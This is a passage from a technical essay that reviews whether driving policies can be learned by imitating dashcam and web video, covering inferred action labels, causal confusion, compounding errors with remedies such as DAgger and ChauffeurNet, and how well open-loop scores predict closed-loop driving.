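Zhang, Peng and Zhou used the labels in a way that didn't require them to be very accurate. They trained an image network to produce similar internal descriptions for frames with similar steering, rather than training a policy to output the labels. Two left turns would then get similar descriptions even if one was in snow and the other in sunshine. For this purpose it hardly matters that a van and a small car need different wheel angles for the same bend. The network then served as the starting point for ordinary behaviour cloning, which still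 needed recorded actions. The YouTube video helped most when these were scarce. With a tenth of the available demonstrations, the resulting policy succeeded 30.7% of the time, against 21.3% for one that started from a standard image-recognition network. With all of them, the figures were 96.0% and 90.7%.

More recent inverse dynamics models cover many settings. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded 335 hours of people playing 31 computer games and trained a single model to infer their inputs. The model predicts the next input and when it occurred, rather than outputting an action for every fixed slice of time as earlier models did. This saves computation when the player does nothing. The model outperformed models trained for one game, worked on games outside its training data, and labelled more than 1,000 hours of gameplay from YouTube. Training it cost about $800.

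The same hand movement turns the view by different amounts depending on a player's mouse settings, and the model can adjust to those settings from context. This ability would be valuable for dashcams because steering varies between cars in much the same way. A model trained on many makes of car with logged controls might learn a similar adjustment, although it would have less information to work from because an ordinary dashcam clip contains no logged steering.

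A broader worry applies to all inferred labels. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, points out that an inverse dynamics model's errors are concentrated at the edges of its training data, where good labels matter most. For driving, the edges include skids, emergency stops and swerves. Recordings of routine city driving contain few of these, and a model trained only on routine examples may well label a skid as a turn.

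### Actions without any labels

Some recent methods start without labelled actions. They learn a *latent action*, a short code for whatever changed between one frame and the next. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two stages. A model first learns the codes from unlabelled video, and the codes then help with planning, training a policy, or generating robot actions.

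The first stage trains two networks together to reduce the error in predicting the next frame. One receives the current and next frames and outputs a code z. The other predicts the next frame from only the current frame and z. The code has to be small, since otherwise it could contain the whole next frame. The hope is that the most compact description of what changed will be something like "the camera moved forward and turned left".

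The training doesn't guarantee this. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) observes that the usual objective doesn't specify which visual changes belong in the code. In dashcam video, a lorry pulling out, a light turning green and the windscreen wipers moving all change the picture, so encoding them also reduces the prediction error. *DynVLA* (2026) therefore explicitly separates changes due to the car's own motion from changes in its surroundings.

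In *INTERACT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such codes contain about the car's own motion. Their model divides each image into seven regions that roughly follow objects. It describes what happens over the next four seconds by choosing one entry from each of three lists, with 32, 64 and 128 entries, which allows 262,144 combinations, or 18 bits. When they trained a small network to recover the car's motion from the codes, its average errors were 0.9 metres in displacement, 2.0 metres per second in change of speed, and 0.95 radians in change of heading.

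Chen and colleagues conclude that the codes retain information about egomotion, and the errors were indeed larger when they used the model's uncompressed features. But 0.95 radians is 54 degrees, more than half of a right-angle turn, which is too large an error for labels used to train a car to steer. They also warn that individual codes "should not be interpreted as deterministic control commands". The codes work better as rough labels for manoeuvres than as records of motion. For each of three behaviours (following another car, stopping behind one and turning right), the example clips shared an entry from the coarsest list.

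Latent actions also help somewhat with planning. On NAVSIM, a benchmark whose score (PDMS) runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, a planner without any of this pretraining scored 90.9. Adding the object regions raised the score to 91.3, and also training the planner to predict the latent actions raised it to 91.6. Adding predictions of how the regions would change raised it to 92.2. In every case the planner still learned its paths from recorded ones, and the video came from research vehicles, not motorists' dashcams. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* lists converting latent actions into commands that a machine can execute as a remaining challenge.

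### SelfD: labels from a model instead of the driver

*SelfD* (Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar, 2022) does not try to recover drivers' actions, because doing so is difficult. It was an early attempt to train a complete planner on web video, and its experiments include a direct comparison with visual odometry.

SelfD started with a planner trained on labelled driving in Boston from the nuScenes dataset. The planner took one image, the car's speed, and a command to go left, right or forward, and predicted waypoints on a top-down map. SelfD then applied this planner to 100 hours of driving video from YouTube. The speed and command were unknown for these frames, so it drew several of each at random for every frame, ran the planner on each combination, and used the predicted waypoints as labels. One image of a junction could yield a slow left turn, a fast one, and a path straight across. Finally, SelfD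 trained a new network from scratch on these labels and fine-tuned it on the Boston data.

The networks were tested on driving in Singapore, which none of them had been trained on. The figures below are the average distance in metres between the predicted waypoints and the driver's path. The comparison used 10 of the 100 hours.

| Labels for the YouTube frames | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
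|---|---|---|
| None (the starting planner) | – | 1.14 |
| Path from visual odometry | 4.63 | 1.09 |
| Planner's path, with speed and command from odometry | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Planner's path, with random speeds and commands | 1.19 | 1.00 |

The 4.63 metres shows how poor the odometry labels were by themselves, but comparing it with the 1.00 metres understates their value, because the 1.00 metres includes fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning, the network pre-trained on odometry labels reached 1.09 metres, slightly better than the starting planner. The random speeds and commands made more difference than the choice of teacher. Without them, the planner's own labels left the network worse than before, at 1.18 metres.

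The gain was larger at night, when the error in Singapore fell from 1.67 to 1.28 metres. The Boston training data included no night driving. Results on sharp turns hardly improved, and a second round of labelling didn't help further. The odometry program dated from 2017, and Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar expected better programs to make the real paths recovered from video more useful.

They also tested the method in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, where the success rate in an unfamiliar town rose from 12% to 25%. The extra images for this test came from the simulator, not from YouTube, so the result supports the labelling technique but is not evidence about web video. Collisions per 10 km rose slightly, from 11.33 to 11.51, and fell to 5.18 only when the training included unlabelled images from the test town.

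SelfD does not assume that the drivers on YouTube drove optimally, because it doesn't use their actions as labels. If one of them runs a red light, the label for that frame is still whatever the planner would have done. The planner learned by imperfectly copying people who drove in Boston, and the YouTube videos only provide new scenes for it to label. As a result, the new policy doesn't pick up bad driving from YouTube, but it can't learn from good driving there either. SelfD still relies on the assumption that the Boston drivers drove well, though they are a smaller group and the developers can at least choose them.

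### Which movements express a choice

Even a perfect record of a car's path wouldn't show what the driver meant to do. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this problem in a post on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward a person is pursuing from their actions. They also discuss the difficulties posed by people's limited information and biases.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots in a cockpit. Someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. A program will treat the blow as evidence of what the pilot values only if it counts the blow as an action rather than a reflex. Deciding which it was requires knowing what went on in the pilot's mind before the blow, and the video doesn't show that. An off-the-shelf action recogniser has an answer built in, and more data won't correct it, because the learning algorithm never observes the mental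 processes that connect what people want to what they do. Steinhardt and Evans add that methods that only copy behaviour have the same problem, since they too must recognise the actions first.

They contrast video with recordings of an expert parking a car, where a log of the controls makes it reasonable to treat the data as state-action pairs. The log shows what the driver's hands and feet did, but not which of those movements were choices. If a wasp lands on a driver's neck and the driver jerks the wheel, the car's data network records the jerk in the same form as a deliberate swerve.

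Labels from egomotion include movements that the driver didn't make. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when another car hits it from behind and pushes it into the junction. Visual odometry will correctly measure the forward motion, and a policy trained on the clip will get an example of setting off on red. Gusts of wind, potholes and ice produce less dramatic cases.

Anyone who prepares labels decides, often unintentionally, how to treat movements such as flinches and abandoned lane changes. NVIDIA smooths the recorded paths for its Alpamayo models to remove sensor noise. Smoothing strong enough to remove a flinch would also make an emergency swerve look gentler. A recogniser with categories such as "turn left" and "stop" has no label for a lane change that the driver started but didn't finish.

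Flinches probably do little damage to a policy that copies ordinary driving, since they are rare and don't all go in the same direction. They are likely to do more damage in emergencies, where reflexes may make up much of the behaviour the policy copies.

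## Causes of the driver's action that the camera does not show

Each training example pairs a label with an observation. Even if the label is accurate, premise 2 requires the observation to contain whatever the driver was responding to, and a camera behind the windscreen misses much of that.

### What the driver knew

Drivers check their mirrors and look over their shoulders. They hear sirens, horns and the engine of a lorry behind a wall. They know where they are going. At a narrow bridge, they look at the other driver's face to work out who will go first. With the iPhone lens from the previous section, a face 20 metres away is only about ten pixels wide. On a familiar road, drivers remember the pothole beyond the bend.

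Suppose a car is catching up with a slow lorry, and the next lane is empty as far ahead as the camera shows. In one recording the driver pulls out to overtake. In another the driver brakes, because there is a motorcycle in the mirror. The two frames could be identical, yet they call for different actions. If o is the frame and h is everything relevant that the frame leaves out, the best a policy can learn from the recordings is

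π(a | o) = Σ p(a | o, h) · p(h | o)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. This is what drivers do on average, weighted by how often each hidden circumstance occurs with that frame.

Say there is a motorcycle in 2% of these cases, and drivers brake only then. A policy trained with cross-entropy will give braking a probability of 2%. A million more examples would make this estimate more precise but would not show which cars had a motorcycle behind them. If the policy always takes the most probable action, it pulls out in front of every motorcycle. If it samples from its probabilities, it pulls out in front of 98% of them, and brakes for no reason in 2% of the other cases.

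More footage helps if the image contains a faint clue to why the driver acted. For example, pedestrians may turn their heads towards an ambulance that is still out of view, and a network with enough examples could learn to connect the two. A motorcycle that the driver sees in the mirror may leave no such clue in the image.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A policy can also go wrong because its input contains too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment about two policies trained on the same drives. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians,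 but the other brakes only when the lamp is on, and the lamp comes on only after the car has started to brake.

The brake lamp is a good predictor of braking because braking takes time. At ten frames a second, a two-second stop gives 20 frames of braking, and the lamp is already lit in 19 of them. It is also much easier to detect than a pedestrian. Learning to act on a signal that accompanies the driver's action without causing it is called *causal confusion*.

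*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard, here a pedestrian, as the hidden cause that links the brake lamp to the driver's next action. The pedestrian makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the lamp. The lamp and the driver's next action are therefore correlated in the recordings, although neither the driver nor the pedestrian pays attention to the lamp.

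The difference can be written as two probabilities:

p(brake | lamp on) and p(brake | do(lamp on))

Drivers might brake in 95% of recorded frames where the dashboard's brake lamp is lit. If something else switched the lamp on, such as a loose wire, they would ignore it and brake at their ordinary rate, perhaps 5%. Behaviour cloning learns the first probability, but the policy needs the second once it is driving, because its own earlier actions then control the lamp. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, getting the second kind of probability right requires knowing which parts of the observation influence the driver. Recordings alone can't reveal this in general.

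De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control problems and Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations but gave them different inputs. One version of the input included the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other version had random noise in its place for the control problems and the original picture for the games. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations left out of training. But when they performed the tasks themselves, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better than the other network but scored fewer points.

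De Haan and colleagues added the misleading signal to these tasks themselves. To show that it also arises naturally, they cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as well as the current view.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
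| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information had lower prediction error but drove worse by all three measures. The collision figures vary a lot between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show which signal the policy was using. But it is hard to explain why an accurate record of the car's path would make driving worse unless the policy relied on it in the wrong way.

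### Finding the real causes by experiment

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing different guesses about what the demonstrator was responding to. They first describe each observation as a list of n separate factors. Each factor may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. For Pong, they compressed each picture into 30 numbers, which gave over a billion possible sets.

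Training a separate network for each set of factors would be impractical. The researchers instead train one network, hiding a random selection of the factors in every example and including in the input which ones are hidden. This network can then act as a separate policy for every possible set. They run it on the games with different sets of factors hidden, record the total reward from each game, and use linear regression to estimate which factors help. In the two simple control problems, this identified the true causes after a few tens of attempts. In Pong and one of the other two games, it raised the score to that of a network trained on pictures compressed in the same way but without the number on the screen.

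They also asked the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. This worked for the control problems but failed for the Atari games. Both versions depend on the factors being properly separated. The results got worse when they scrambled the inputs of one control problem so that each number mixed causes with irrelevant signals.

The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues is hard to apply to driving. The person in a YouTube video can't be questioned, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to put a human driver into dangerous situations to see what they do. The alternative is to let unproven policies drive and reward the good ones, which requires a simulator and a reward. Cloning was attractive partly because it needed neither. De Haan and colleagues had tested the remedy only in synthetic settings and left realistic ones for later.

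### The car that never sets off

Dashcams rarely film the dashboard. But dashcam video does contain a signal that works like the lamp, namely the car's own recent motion.

Suppose a clip has 100 frames. The car waits at a red light, the light turns green, and the car drives off. The driver's action changes once, from waiting to moving, so a policy that repeats the driver's last action is right in 99 of the 100 frames. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action, so a car waiting at a red light never sets off, even after the light turns green.

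A policy that responds to the light but reacts a second late is wrong in three frames, so it scores 97%, and it gets across the junction. An open-loop test wrongly ranks it below the policy that repeats the last action. Collecting more clips of the same kind doesn't help, because repeating the last action is still right 99% of the time.

Sampling would eventually get the first car moving, but at a bad moment. If the policy gives a change of action a 1% probability in every frame, the car will set off after 33 seconds on average, whatever colour the light is.

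*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem. The *inertia problem* affects policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. The *copycat problem* affects policies that receive a series of past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. The term "inertia problem" comes from a 2019 study by Codevilla and co-authors, which confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving. Both problems can also affect a moving car. KE:SAI describes a policy that holds its speed and brakes too late when the car in front slows down. It uses the two names interchangeably and attributes the problem to most recorded driving being uneventful, so the current speed explains most of the future speed.

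In Xu and colleagues' tests on Nexar's dashcam clips, predictions from the car's previous speed alone beat guessing by 38 percentage points, compared with 42.5 for their best image model. With four possible actions and three predictions per second, a stationary car will nearly always still be stationary at the next prediction, and a fast one will nearly always be going straight.

This doesn't prove that the image models were copying past motion. The one that received a single frame and no speed still did slightly better than speed alone, so the scene is informative, though a single frame can also show that the car is standing at a stop line. Adding speed to the recurrent image model made it slightly worse, whereas causal confusion usually improves predictions on recordings and makes the driving worse. A difference this small may be chance, but it suggests that the frames already gave the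 network most of the information that the speed could add. Nobody let these networks drive, so we can't tell how many would have set off at a green light.

Xu and colleagues could have run an easy check by scoring only the frames in which the driver's action changes. The 100-frame clip has one such frame, and the policy that repeats the last action gets it wrong.

One proposed remedy is to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal description of the scene. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), a second network tries to infer the previous action from that description, and training penalises the policy when the second network succeeds. The policy must still keep the other information it needs to predict the next action. This method greatly reduced copying in six simulated control tasks where the input was a short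 list of exact measurements, such as joint angles. With images as the input, the improvement wasn't significant.

Some researchers reject the causal account and attribute these failures to feedback, in which the policy's actions change the situations it later encounters. The two explanations are largely compatible. Repeating the last action is harmless on recordings and becomes a problem only when the policy itself took that action.

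### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

The strongest evidence on missing information comes from the CARLA simulator, where researchers can control what information the demonstrator has. The demonstrator is usually a program with access to the exact position and speed of everything on the map, and the learner is a network that copies the program from camera images and other sensor data. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) studied how much this difference in information matters.

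The demonstrator can have information that the learner lacks in three ways. It reacts to road users that the learner's sensors can't detect, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. It has the exact speed and acceleration of other vehicles, so it can pass them with margins that would be unsafe for a learner with only rough estimates. It also follows a detailed route, while the learner gets only a single point to head for.

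Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the demonstrator to reduce the first two. The new version ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It brakes near visible hazards even if it calculates that it won't collide with them, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction. They then collected the same amount of driving as before and trained the same network on it.

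The main measure is CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. When the learner trained on the new demonstrator's driving instead of the old one's, its score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on 36 routes of about two kilometres each, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on 220 short routes. The old and new demonstrators scored about the same on both sets, so the learner's improvement did not come from the new one driving better.

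The network and the dataset stayed the same size, so the improvement must come from the demonstrations. Visibility may explain only part of it, because the new demonstrator is also more cautious, and caution may suit an error-prone learner for other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same principles apply to human demonstrations.

Neither human drivers nor dashcams can see through vans, which removes one of the worst mismatches between what the driver knows and what the video shows. But drivers also use mirrors, hearing and memory, and a developer can't ask them to repeat the recorded drives without these. The developer could instead look for clips in which the driver reacted to something off camera. For example, a motorcycle that made the driver brake may overtake and come into view a few seconds later. The developer could then leave out the earlier frames or give them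 less weight. This wouldn't catch causes that never come into view.

Even when the camera shows the cause, the learner may not identify it. In a September 2026 talk summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger, one of Nguyen's co-authors, described a test of leading policies on simulated routes with unfamiliar objects and events. The policies had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and did not respond to new ones. They had apparently learned to swerve for certain objects, although the demonstrator had swerved because something was in the way.

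### More sensors, a route or a longer memory

Giving the policy more of the information the driver had may solve part of this problem. In LEAD's tests on the long routes, the learner scored 43 with cameras alone, 52 with laser scanners (LiDAR) or radar added, and 54 with both. Covering all directions mattered less. With both LiDAR and radar, a 140-degree front view scored 57 and a full 360-degree view scored 54, a difference within the variation between training runs. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of mirrors to a human driver, because the LEAD demonstrator was designed to disregard what was outside the learner's view.

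Extra sensors can also add misleading signals. Many dashcams have a microphone, which could let a policy respond to sirens. The microphone also records the indicator clicking and the engine, both of which the driver controls. A policy could learn to change lanes when the indicator clicks, and would then have the same problem as the policy that waits for the brake lamp.

The trials with turn commands showed that route information gives a model something it otherwise lacks. *Navigation Integrated End-To-End Path Planning Development and Vehicle Testing* (2026) adds this information to openpilot, an open-source driving system, on the grounds that models without it are unreliable at junctions. The planner receives the shape of the route, the distance to the next manoeuvre and a navigation instruction.

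But a policy can also rely on the route. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) notes that leading CARLA policies recover surprisingly well from their own errors, and that they receive map points in the centre of the lane. Steering towards the next point brings a stray car back on course without using any view of the road. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the point was in a neighbouring lane, the policy steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. They removed a component that fed the point in at a late stage of the network, and instead supplied the point alongside the description of the scene. This raised the score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Adding the previous and following points raised it to 42.1. The policy then left its route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back to the points.

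A longer memory is the most difficult case because a policy needs one. The frames that show whether the van on the main road is moving also show whether the policy's own car is moving, so a recording can't provide the useful history without the misleading history. De Haan and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which adding history made policies drive worse.

The most recent attempt to get the benefit without the harm, KE:SAI's open training recipe of November 2026, withholds easy signals until the network has learned to extract the harder ones. In the first stage, the network learns only to recognise the road layout and the objects on the road, without the car's speed or route. In the second stage, it receives the current speed and learns to plan a path. It receives the route points in the third stage, when the part of the network that interprets images can no longer change.

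KE:SAI reports that, for the same amount of computing, withholding the route points until the third stage works better than giving them to the planner from the start. This is direct evidence about the route but only indirect evidence about speed. The recipe does use some history. The network receives one frame from a second earlier, which KE:SAI counts among the recipe's four central elements. KE:SAI argues that a planner with a single frame can infer how the scene is changing only from its own speed. A little history may therefore reduce copying by giving the policy better information, although a long record of the car's own path made results worse in the Grand Theft Auto experiment.

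Bansal and colleagues randomly hid the inputs that could reveal past actions, which helped in some of de Haan's tasks but less than searching for the true causes did. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, which dashcam footage doesn't include, to steer the learner towards the parts of the image that matter. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* observes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another form. It names one general alternative, to keep asking the demonstrator what to do while the policy is driving, but this is expensive and can't be done with an archive of old dashcam video.

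## Errors that build up once the copy drives itself

Even if the labels are accurate, the camera shows everything relevant and the filmed driver never makes a mistake, a policy trained on that footage can still drive badly. It will make small errors of its own, and each one changes the situation it has to deal with next. Premise 3, that a small error on recordings means a small error when driving, can therefore be false.

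### From a small error to an unfamiliar view

A car is travelling at 50 km/h in the middle of its lane when the policy steers slightly wrong and leaves it pointing one degree to the right. The car now drifts sideways at about 24 centimetres a second, so after two seconds it is about half a metre off centre and still heading for the kerb. A careful driver would have corrected the drift much earlier, so the training footage contains few or no frames that look like the current camera view. The policy's next error is therefore likely to be larger, which moves the car to a position even less like those in the footage.

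*Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations in the training recordings and those the trained policy gets into when it drives. Training reduces the policy's average error in the recorded situations, but safety depends on its error in the situations it encounters while driving. More footage of the same careful driver does little to reduce the shift.

### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from the driver's action in the driver's own situations, and J the expected total cost of a drive. Then

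J(policy) ≤ J(driver) + T²ε

Until its first error, the policy is in the same situations as the driver, so the chance of an error at some point in the drive is at most Tε. After that, training places no limit on what the policy does, and up to T decisions may each add a loss of 1. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of T²ε on the expected total loss.

Suppose the error rate ε is 0.0001 and the drive lasts T = 1,000 decisions, which takes under two minutes at ten decisions a second. If each error spoiled only one decision, the expected number of spoiled decisions would be Tε = 0.1. If an error can spoil the rest of the drive, the upper bound is T²ε = 100. The expected number reaches that bound if all the risk falls on the first decision, which then has a 10% chance of spoiling all 1,000. If the risk were spread evenly over the drive, the expected number would be about 50. Doubling the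 length of the drive doubles Tε but quadruples the bound.

Even if the driver is perfect and has a cost of zero, the T²ε term remains. This term is a worst case, and some cloned policies do much better. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, and reports that it then drove for hours without a collision. However, the car was alone on the road, and the policy took points along the lane centre as input, which help to bring a stray car back. Kieto also describes these drives as observed rather than measured.

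The theoretical results are worse for steering. The T² bound is based on how often the policy exactly matches the driver. This makes sense for choices like "stop" or "straight", but a policy never matches a steering angle exactly. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a suitable loss function can remove the penalty for longer tasks when the actions are discrete, but this result does not carry over to continuous control, where one deviation can lead to a larger one. If each decision enlarges the existing deviation by 5%, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 decisions.

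Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such exponential growth can occur even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a policy that imitates the expert closely enough for one destabilises the other. The proof applies to smooth, deterministic policies, and the systems are mathematical constructions, not cars. In simulations of one such system, errors grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time or sampled its actions with a diffusion model, a close relative of flow matching. Many current driving policies use one or both of these methods.

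### Teaching the policy to recover

The oldest remedy is to alter the training images so that the car appears to be off course. Pomerleau shifted and rotated ALVINN's camera images in software and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. NVIDIA also trained its 2016 network on shifted and rotated views, some of them from cameras mounted to the left and right of the main one. For example, a frame recorded in the lane centre can be shifted to show the view from half a metre to the right, then labelled with a gentle left turn.

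Altering recorded frames to show the car off course requires knowing the camera's geometry, and an engineer has to decide how the car should recover. It works only near the recorded course, because software can't reconstruct what the camera didn't record, such as the area behind a parked van. It is also less useful for errors in speed, because a single frame of a stop sign looks the same at 30 km/h as at 50, even though the car needs to brake harder at 50.

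Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the policy make its own errors and then asked the expert about them. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and a policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the program records the situations it gets into.
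3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
4. A new policy trains on all the examples so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the policies themselves create, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to five units of cost, the earlier example gives 0.5 plus the constant instead of 100. If some errors can't be undone, such as driving off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

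Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy that only copied a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. They also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where premise 3 failed even though the demonstrator was a near-optimal program that could compute the exact consequences of every move. The program always jumped over obstacles from well before them. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck because it had no example of getting out.

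### Crashes that never happened

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, and on a real road it also requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a Waymo paper, avoided both requirements by altering its recordings, which covered about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy's input was a top-down drawing rather than camera images. The drawing showed the lanes, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes.

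Bansal and colleagues took a recorded path, moved the car at the path's midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point to the original end. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. They kept these on purpose, and added loss terms that penalised the policy when its predicted position overlapped other road users or the area off the road. They also switched off the terms that rewarded imitation for a random half of the training examples.

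They then tested several versions in closed-loop simulation. All of them handled simple lane following, stop signs and red lights. In 20 trials that started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the policy trained by plain cloning never recovered. The version that added altered paths recovered in half of them. The final version, which also used the extra loss terms and partly switched off imitation, recovered in all 20. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the other versions hit it about half the time and the final version hit it in 10% of trials. The final version also had its own failure, grazing the edge of the road in two trials as it tried to get around a slow car.

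The policy later drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. They expected further progress to come from exploring rare situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. The policy was already not a pure copy of the recorded driving. The recordings contained no crashes, so the penalty for crashing came from the added loss terms.

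### What old dashcam footage allows

DAgger would need a hired driver to say what to do in unfamiliar situations, since the filmed motorists can't be asked. The policy would also have to drive, in a car or a simulator, to get into those situations.

ChauffeurNet's method needs the positions of the road edges and of everyone on the road. Bansal and colleagues warn that such alterations would be difficult to make from raw sensor data. A developer could try to reconstruct the scene from the video first, but the reconstruction would have the errors described earlier.

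Shifted views are the most practical option, but they depend on the scale of the scene, which is usually uncertain for web video. If a program underestimates lengths by a third, a shift meant to be half a metre is really three-quarters of a metre, and the steering label is correspondingly wrong.

Researchers who collect their own data can also disturb the demonstrator's driving. In the CARLA simulator, Codevilla, López and colleagues added jolts to the demonstrator's steering in 10% of the data, so that the recordings included recoveries (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018). Researchers can't do this to a drive that has already happened, and careful drivers seldom get into positions they need to recover from.

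A large archive has one advantage here, which is that tens of thousands of motorists vary more in how they drive than a few professionals do. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual course. Some motorists wander across their lane and correct themselves, but cloning copies the wandering along with the correction. A developer who keeps only the best drivers, to make premise 4 more plausible, also removes many of the examples that would help with premise 3.

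### Does low error on recordings predict good driving?

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering models and compared their errors on recordings with their success at reaching destinations in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the recordings came from a single forward camera and an undisturbed demonstrator, as most dashcam footage does. Adding jolts to the test recordings raised it to 0.54, and adding two side cameras raised it to 0.77. Two models had similar average errors, yet one completed most of its journeys and the other crashed on every one. A single large mistake in a turn can cause a crash while hardly changing the average error.

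They also re-evaluated the dashcam-trained networks of Xu and colleagues, again only on recordings. The best network was right 83.3% of the time overall, but in only 50.7% of turns.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could move in opposite directions. It used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A small network that received only the lane centre and the car's own motion, with no information about other road users, had the best open-loop score of the planners tested, 86 out of 100. In closed loop with reactive traffic it scored 54, and in one example its errors accumulated until it left the road. A rule-based formula more than twenty years old, which follows the lane centre and keeps its distance, scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop.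 The simulator supplied a perfect map and the exact positions of other vehicles, which suits hand-written rules.

Compounding errors explain only part of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores. In one of Dauner's scenarios, the formula chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score but did no harm on the road. Guan and colleagues list such penalties for valid alternatives among the reasons the scores disagree. Others include recorded traffic that doesn't react and differences in the controllers that carry out the plans.

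Distance from the human path also predicts driving performance poorly for newer planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for seven of them and finds no significant correlation between this distance and driving score on Bench2Drive. The planner that stayed closest to the human path had the second-lowest driving score. PDMS, which checks a planned path for collisions and progress, predicted driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But PDMS gives no points for resembling the driver, so this result does little to support imitation. The planner with the best collision score came only fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove too slowly. The study suggests a "snowball effect", in which a car that is slightly slow misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time.

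The best evidence for premise 3 comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As computing power grew, both the error on recordings (open-loop error) and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell. They point out that earlier studies compared planners with different designs, whereas theirs varied only the scale. This objection is fair and suggests that a developer who enlarges one model can learn something from its open-loop error. However, Baniodeh and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A lower failure count therefore partly reflects closer imitation of the human driver, whether or not that person drove well.

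More data also seems to have diminishing returns. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies failed less often in closed-loop simulation as the training set grew, but the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. Waymo still uses closed-loop testing despite its own result. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it calls replaying recorded data insufficient and closed-loop simulation critical.

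## What it means to assume that a demonstration is optimal

If the first three premises hold, the policy drives the way the recorded motorists drove. Concluding that it drives well also requires premise 4, that the recorded action was the right one. Researchers usually state this premise by calling the demonstrator *optimal*, but the word has several meanings, some much easier to believe of an ordinary motorist than others.

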